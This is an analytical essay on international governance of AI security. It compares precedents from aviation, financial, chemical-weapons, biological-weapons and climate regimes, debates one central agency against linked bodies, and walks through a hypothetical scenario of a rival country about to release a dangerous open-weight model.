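Certification, like any licence from the home state, could apply to an open-weight model before its release. After release, the trade restrictions would lose most of their effect. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. A member state could forbid companies to sell services based on an uncertified model, and large companies would probably obey, but people would keep using private copies.

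FATF relies on banks to check their customers, which is a precedent for requiring companies that rent out computing power to do the same. Criminals avoid the banks' checks by using cash, much as people with their own chips could avoid checks by the rental companies.

Inspectors can watch a state destroy its chemical weapons, but they could not confirm that every copy of an AI model had been deleted. The ban on biological weapons applies to anyone who misuses a germ, wherever it came from, so a similar ban on using AI for certain attacks would cover open models too, although it would give no warning of an attack. A scientific panel could warn governments about what open models can do, provided it reported quickly.

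### Fast change

Most of these regimes work on a timescale of years, while the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. FATF's current round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention hold a full review every five years. The IPCC published its 2013 and 2021 assessments of the physical science of climate change eight years apart. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of chemicals in November 2019, more than a year after attackers in England used an unlisted Novichok nerve agent.

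Aviation copes better with changing technology because ICAO audits a government's ability to supervise, which changes more slowly than aircraft. An AI certificate could likewise require a regulator to have skilled staff, access to models before release and the power to stop a launch. Those requirements would stay useful even when the tests used on models went out of date. The tests would still need frequent revision, and Ho and colleagues suggest that a standards body could work with faster groups of experts. For urgent risks, they would let a small group of leading AI states act first.

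Improving the standards may also depend on information that governments want to keep secret. If a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the computing threshold ought to fall, but the company's government may not want to tell the organisation why. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could consider a state's recommended standard without seeing the technical reasons for it. Other members would then have to trust that the standard was not designed to hurt their companies.

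### If the United States or China stays out

Trade restrictions work in aviation partly because large countries need access to one another's airports. AI is different because a country that excluded American models would lose some of the most useful technology available.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country earns 100 a year from AI exports: 40 from the United States, 20 from China and 40 from everyone else. Meeting the safety standards costs it 50. If every market requires a certificate, the country joins, since staying out would cost it 100. If the United States leaves the system, the certificate still protects exports worth 60, which is more than the 50 it costs to comply. But under the stronger version of the proposal, the country would also have to stop importing American AI. If that costs it another 30, membership costs 80 and protects only 60, so the country leaves too, which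 makes the certificate worth less to the remaining members.

Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off this kind of cascade. A weaker version that let each member decide whether to ban imports would be more likely to survive but would put less pressure on Washington. China's absence would do less damage in this example. The certificate would still protect 80, so the country would stay unless giving up Chinese AI cost it more than 30.

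FATF has little leverage over the largest economies, and one large country ended the talks on biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention was more successful because the United States and Russia both joined and destroyed their declared stocks. But they had already agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons, whereas the United States and China still see advanced AI as a source of power.

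Climate science is the regime best able to continue without a major power. President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC in January 2026, but the panel can still assess published research, including work by Americans. A US withdrawal would weaken an AI panel more, because American companies hold much of the best evidence about frontier models and do not publish all of it.

| | Aviation | Money laundering | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Climate science |
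|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it control? | How governments supervise airlines | How governments and banks guard against dirty money | Toxic chemicals and the plants that handle them | Germs and toxins used as weapons | Nothing; it assesses research |
| Whom does it bind? | States, and airlines through national law | Most states in practice, and banks through national law | States, with inspections of private plants | States | Nobody |
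| Why do states join? | Their airlines need foreign airports | Their banks need foreign banks | Rivals disarm; trade and technical help | Rivals make the same promise at little cost | They get a say in the summary |
| What happens to rule-breakers? | Large markets can refuse their flights | Public listing; foreign banks withdraw | Loss of rights; recommended limits on trade; referral to the Security Council | Consultations or a complaint to the Security Council | There are no rules to break |
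| What could it lend to AI? | Audits of national regulators | Checks on customers by companies that rent out computing power | Inspections that protect company secrets | A ban on certain uses, whoever built the model | A shared account of the evidence |
| What could it not lend? | Control of models already downloaded | Pressure on the United States or China | A fixed list of dangerous items | Detection of secret work | Rules or access to company data |

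## Should AI security have one central body or many linked ones?

A central body makes the most sense where one careless holder of a dangerous model could endanger everyone, and linked bodies where a danger is hard to notice and several testers are more likely to find it than one. Both designs need the consent of the United States and China, and neither can retrieve model weights once a developer has published them.

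In 2020, Cihon and colleagues compared a central body with many linked ones, using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree and set out six trade-offs. Later events allow a partial test of each trade-off.

### Political power and participation

One body with clear authority can settle conflicts that separate bodies leave unresolved. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are potent greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators were soon trying to cut greenhouse gases under a separate treaty, but nobody had authority over both treaties, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment to phase HFCs down. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided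 trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

On political power, Cihon and colleagues therefore favour a central body. AI security has a similar conflict. Some governments promote open-weight models as a way to help poorer countries, while others see the strongest of these models as a danger, and no existing body can settle the matter. But a central body depends heavily on its strongest members. The WTO's appeals body, for example, stopped taking new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in their 2020 paper, noting that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund all had American support and may simply have turned state power into institutions.

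A central body should also be cheaper to take part in. A small country sends one delegation instead of ten, and one secretariat hires the machine-learning experts that several would otherwise compete for. The evidence since 2020 fits this argument. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a 2024 count by a United Nations advisory body he was working for at the time. In that count, only the G7 members belonged to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and a hundred states belonged to none. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds that only a few states participate continuously in the main initiatives. Cost cannot be the only reason for low participation, though, because several of these initiatives came from clubs that choose their members.

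Wide participation is less urgent for AI security than for most subjects, at least while two countries host nearly all the frontier developers.

### Slowness and brittleness

The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Large groups are especially slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks to be particularly slow because a few states have much more at stake than the rest and companies know more about AI than governments do.

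New AI bodies have appeared quickly. The World AI Cooperation Organization went from proposal to signature in a year, and the UN created its scientific panel within a year of deciding to have one. But neither body requires its members to restrict anything, so their speed is not evidence that governments could agree on inspections as fast.

A central body may also be brittle. If it fails in public, governments may be reluctant to try again, and if it survives but does little, it can block something better. Companies need to lobby only one place to influence it, although large companies can afford to send people to every forum in a scattered system. The paper warns that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

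Since 2020, loose arrangements have shown the opposite weakness: they change too easily. Britain held a summit on AI safety in 2023, and several countries set up safety institutes around that time. Chesterman recalls that within two years the British and American institutes had new names and the summit series had replaced "safety" with "action". Many who attended the 2025 meeting thought it was more like a trade show. An institute can keep doing the same work under a new name, but a series of summits has no charter to keep governments to its original subject.

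### Breadth against depth

An agreement can usually have many members or strict duties, but not both. Negotiators kept most duties in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change non-binding so that the American president could join without a Senate vote, but the next president still withdrew the United States.

This trade-off has the clearest support from recent events. The UN's AI bodies are open to every country but cannot make rules. The World AI Cooperation Organization has 38 signatories and no inspectors. The EU's AI Act carries penalties but covers only one market. No AI agreement yet combines wide membership with strict security duties, and guarding dangerous models requires both.

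Cihon and colleagues suggest a "critical mass" approach, in which governments would negotiate several smaller treaties instead of one comprehensive one, so that a powerful state could join some of them even if it refused the rest. Climate policy offers a disputed precedent. Some scholars think an American-led partnership of Asia-Pacific countries helped by getting voluntary promises from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

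### Forum shopping and coordination

The 2020 paper does not take a side on the last two trade-offs. Having a choice of forums lets governments avoid strict rules, but it can also let a cause that is stuck in one forum make progress in another. The paper's example is autonomous weapons, where talks under a UN weapons convention were slow and campaigners threatened to take the subject elsewhere. The UN General Assembly has since held its own consultations, but there is still no treaty, so it is too early to say whether the second forum helped.

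There has been little forum shopping over AI security, because there are few binding rules to escape. Forum shopping is easier in technical standards, where several international bodies write rules for AI and companies can choose among them (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024, *Global AI governance*).

Separate bodies can also coordinate without a central one. Many trade agreements took decades to come together in the WTO, but AI bodies have moved faster. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the origins of the G7's code of conduct for developers. American and European officials agreed in 2023 to draft a code, the White House obtained promises from leading companies, and the G7 turned those promises into its own text. The OECD then added its reporting scheme, and 49 governments outside the G7 joined a group supporting the code. But all this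 happened among the United States and its partners. China signed the declaration at the 2023 summit in Britain but not the one at the next summit, in Seoul.

The 2020 paper proposed monitoring three things before deciding whether to centralise: whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies work together, and whether they fill gaps. There is still little conflict between their rules, and bodies within one camp coordinate well. They do worst at filling gaps. The paper named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and human-level machine intelligence as problems without clear coverage in international law, and neither has a treaty six years later.

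### The case for strengthening what exists

Roberts and colleagues call the present arrangement a "weak regime complex", in which institutions occasionally borrow from one another but mostly work alone. They see two kinds of obstacle to a stronger arrangement. States distrust each other and have no government above them, and international institutions have become harder to run as their membership has grown and their mandates have begun to overlap. A new agency would face both obstacles at its founding. It would also need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies are developing, and those companies would have a larger financial stake in influencing it than the nuclear industry ever did.

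They would rather have existing bodies adopt common goals, share information, form partnerships and agree on how to settle conflicts. Their model is climate policy after the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, when governments stopped relying on a single global agreement and encouraged cities and companies to act as well. They admit that states compete harder over AI than over climate. Another difference is that partial efforts add up in climate policy but not in guarding dangerous models.

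In their 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Klein and Patrick argue for flexibility much as Keohane and Victor do, and add that separate bodies can make progress without treaties. But they expect collective security to be the hardest part, and they describe cyberspace governance as a warning of how far a regime complex can fragment when major powers disagree.

Kerry and colleagues use the internet as their model for AI governance. The internet has no central governing body, and if one route fails, a message takes another. They argue that AI governance could be just as hard to disable if many bodies shared the work. They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison, which is that engineers have had to add security to the internet after it was built.

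Having more institutes test an AI model makes the world safer, but having more companies hold a dangerous one increases the risk. Suppose five institutes test a model, and each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a dangerous ability. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. Now suppose five companies hold a dangerous model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it safe for a year. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Common testing standards save work, but if the five institutes all use the same test, they will tend to miss the same things and lose much of their advantage.

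*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites the political economist Elinor Ostrom in support of distributed governance. Ostrom studied how communities manage water and fisheries without a single authority. She found that in the successful cases, people monitored one another and penalised those who took too much. However, rival AI developers cannot monitor each other's laboratories in the same way.

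The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is more accepting of national differences, but it covers how banks, hospitals and cities adopt AI. Bad rules for these uses mostly harm the people who live under them.

### When one lax holder is enough

A central body makes most sense for the five companies in the example. If it raised each company's chance of keeping the model safe from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that all five keep it safe would rise from 59 to 95 per cent. If it reached only four of them, that chance would be 86 per cent. A network of institutes could in principle do as well, but each club looks after its own members, and nobody is responsible for a company that belongs to none. A central body could keep one list of holders and be required to check them all.

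This argument supports a narrow agency more than a broad one. Chesterman thinks the main gap in AI governance is the lack of red lines against AI that people cannot control or contain. He would add minimal rules that make an AI system's actions traceable to a person, company or state. In his view, governments can deal with bias and unsafe products under existing laws. Cihon and colleagues also think a central body could work well if it covered a coherent set of issues.

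But founding an agency does not make anyone join it, and the fifth company in the example might be in a country that stays out. Centralisation also adds risks. If the agency's security standard has a flaw, every company that follows it has the same flaw. And if the agency keeps files on the dangerous abilities of each model, spies could get all of that information by breaking into one place.

### Does strategic AI fall outside both designs?

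Both designs assume that governments can treat AI security as a shared problem. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, denies this for the systems that states value most. Max separates commercial AI, which has customers and regulators, from strategic AI, which states develop for military and intelligence purposes. Commercial AI has a regime complex of overlapping bodies with some common aims. Strategic AI has only opposing camps, such as NATO and the Chinese military. Since the institutions in a regime complex must govern the same issue, Max concludes that strategic AI falls outside regime complexity.

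This is right by definition about weapons programmes, because two rival armies are not institutions governing a common problem. Max also argues that institutions need shared norms, openness about capabilities and ways to verify promises in order to form, and that strategic AI lacks these. Yet when the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles, they had few shared norms and little openness, and they relied on their own satellites for verification. Nuclear weapons, which are as strategic as any technology, have had a regime complex for decades.

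A government can also easily move a product between the commercial and strategic categories of AI. In June 2026 the American government put two of Anthropic's commercial models under export controls and lifted the controls 18 days later. Max expects struggles over the line between the categories and cites the American chip controls of 2022 as an example. But if a government can change a product's category and change it back within three weeks, the two are hardly separate domains.

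Max predicts that cooperation on commercial AI will continue alongside rivalry over strategic AI. This prediction relies on a 2020 study in which trade and energy ties between the European Union and Russia had survived a political crisis. Those ties broke down after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU banned most imports of Russian oil and lost or gave up most of the pipeline gas it had bought from Russia. Commercial cooperation on AI could break down just as fast.

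Max's warning is still useful in practice because neither an agency nor a network is likely to get inside military laboratories. Limits on military AI would probably have to come from direct agreements between Washington and Beijing, as limits on missiles did between Washington and Moscow. If governments move more frontier development into secret military programs, either design will govern less of it.

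### Designs that can change with the technology

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. According to the Institute for Law & AI, where he works, the book covers changes in how people use AI and how it affects society, changes in international law brought about by AI, and changes in the politics among AI institutions. Maas argues that many governance approaches will prove too static unless they adapt to all three.

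According to Chesterman, Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because the same technique can serve good and bad ends, and would focus on capabilities instead. For AI security, a rule might cover any model that can break into a power grid's control systems. This rule would still apply if developers changed their training methods, but it would be harder to apply than a limit on computing power, because testers would have to look for the capability and might miss it.

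Limits on computing power can adapt too, if someone has the authority to change them. Maas notes in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that the United States revised its threshold for a "supercomputer" six times, from 195 million theoretical operations a second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. On average, the threshold doubled about every 14 months. One government could do this alone, but a treaty needs a procedure for it. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the change binds all members. Adding a new group of chemicals, such as HFCs, takes an amendment that states must ratify. An AI treaty could use the same division, with a quick vote to change a threshold and ratification for a new kind of duty. Cihon and colleagues also suggest expiry dates that force members to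 renew or replace old rules.

However, the power to adjust a rule is valuable, and Chesterman criticises Maas for paying too little attention to power. Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times in the book but does not explain why the states and companies that could act would want to. The United States and China would probably each demand a veto over new thresholds, which would slow the procedure again.

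### Four ways to join separate bodies

Governments that do not want a single agency could link existing bodies in four ways. Each way requires one party to have some power and another to agree.

| Link | Power it needs | Consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Money, expertise and a recognised mandate, but no right to command | The bodies being steered and the governments that pay for them |
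| Mutual recognition of tests | Legal power to accept a foreign result, and to stop accepting it | Both governments, and whoever controls access to the models |
| Shared incident registry | National laws that make companies report, and staff who can keep secrets | Governments wherever companies hold dangerous models |
| Core group with wider membership later | Control over frontier developers, advanced chips or large markets | The United States and China first, then states that did not write the rules |

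An orchestrator steers other bodies by supporting, convening and endorsing them. Stix calls it a "coordinator institution" and describes a neutral back office that helps its members share lessons and avoid duplicate work. It still has influence, because efforts it leaves out lose support. Members with more resources can also dominate the common position. Roberts and colleagues suggest the OECD for the economic and social side of AI. They would have the more representative G20 assign it particular tasks, as the G20 has done on international tax, because many countries regard the OECD as a largely European club. AI security would need an orchestrator that China trusted with more sensitive matters.

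Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's test of a model instead of repeating it. Kerry and colleagues mention this as a task for the AI safety institutes, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* expects countries that are good at arranging it to gain influence. But one lax tester can then let a dangerous model into every participating country. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem when they relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. Governments could reduce the risk by repeating a random sample of each other's model tests.

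Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, think a warning system may be more feasible in the short term than other security measures. The OECD already tracks AI incidents, but they want a system that more countries join and that leads to a response. One of their models is the search for dangerous asteroids, in which astronomers have found 95 per cent of the nearby ones more than a kilometre across. Unlike asteroids, AI incidents involve companies that may have reasons to hide them, so an AI registry would need a legal duty to report. The registry should also cover dangerous test results, since a list of incidents would not include an ability that nobody has used yet.

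A core group would start with the states that matter most and admit others later. Kerry and colleagues argue that broad agreement on military AI is impossible until the United States and China agree. World trade rules grew this way, from 19 countries in 1947 to 125 parties in a later round of negotiations. But latecomers may reject rules they did not help to write. Roberts and colleagues note that some states refused to join Council of Europe conventions for this reason and pressed for a UN process instead. They got one for cybercrime, and the General Assembly adopted a separate convention in December 2024 that now exists alongside the Council of Europe's.

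### A dangerous discovery, three weeks before a release

Suppose government testers in Country A find that a local company's new model can take over power grid control systems without expert help. In Country B, a rival power, a developer plans to publish the weights of a comparable model in 21 days and has not tested it for this ability.

In the linked design, institutes share testing methods, a registry collects incident reports and the two governments can contact each other directly. In the central design, both countries belong to an agency that sets standards, receives reports and sends inspectors. The times in the table are invented.

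| Step | Linked bodies | Central agency |
|---|---|---|
| A's testers report the finding | To their own government, 2 days | To the agency, as the treaty requires, 2 days |
| Someone decides to warn B | A's government, 7 days | The agency's staff, 2 days |
| B arranges a test | With its own testers, 3 days | By admitting inspectors, 7 days |
| Testers examine B's model | 5 days | 5 days |
| B's government decides what to do | 2 days | 2 days |
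| Total | 19 days | 18 days |

The totals are close because each design has one slow decision. With linked bodies, Country A's government must decide whether to warn B through the direct channel. Its allies' institutes might learn of the finding within days, but B is not in their network. If the registry covers only incidents, it would not include the finding either, because nothing has happened yet. A's government may hesitate because a warning would reveal to a rival what A's models can do, and because A's own intelligence services may want to use the ability. B might also dismiss a vague warning as a trick to delay a competitor, but could learn how to attack a grid from a detailed one.

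With a central agency, A's government cannot lawfully withhold the finding unless it claims a national security exemption. B has more reason to believe an international staff than to believe its rival. The slow decision comes when inspectors ask to see B's model. If the agency's threshold for listing models is 10^25 training operations, B's model may not be listed, because some strong open-weight models probably took fewer. If B refuses access, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, but B or an ally may have a veto, and three weeks is very little time.

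In both designs, only B's government can stop the publication. It could do so within hours if it wanted to, as the American order to Anthropic showed. Other countries with the same kind of power grid have no say in the decision. They might hear earlier through an agency they belong to, but each additional government that learns the details could leak them.

Governments could remove much of the delay by agreeing in advance that a credible warning postpones publication for, say, 30 days. This rule would work with either design. B would worry that A might use false warnings to hold back B's companies. To discourage this, the rule could require A to keep its own model off the market for the same 30 days. But the rule would not bind a developer in a third country that had not accepted it.

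If B's developer publishes the weights on day 21, inspectors can no longer contain them. Software makers, electricity companies and national cyber-defence agencies then have to repair the systems at risk. A loose network suits this work well because each can start without waiting for the others. A's government can also start the repairs without B's consent. If it tells the makers of the grid software as soon as its testers report, they have almost three weeks to fix the flaws before anyone can download the weights.
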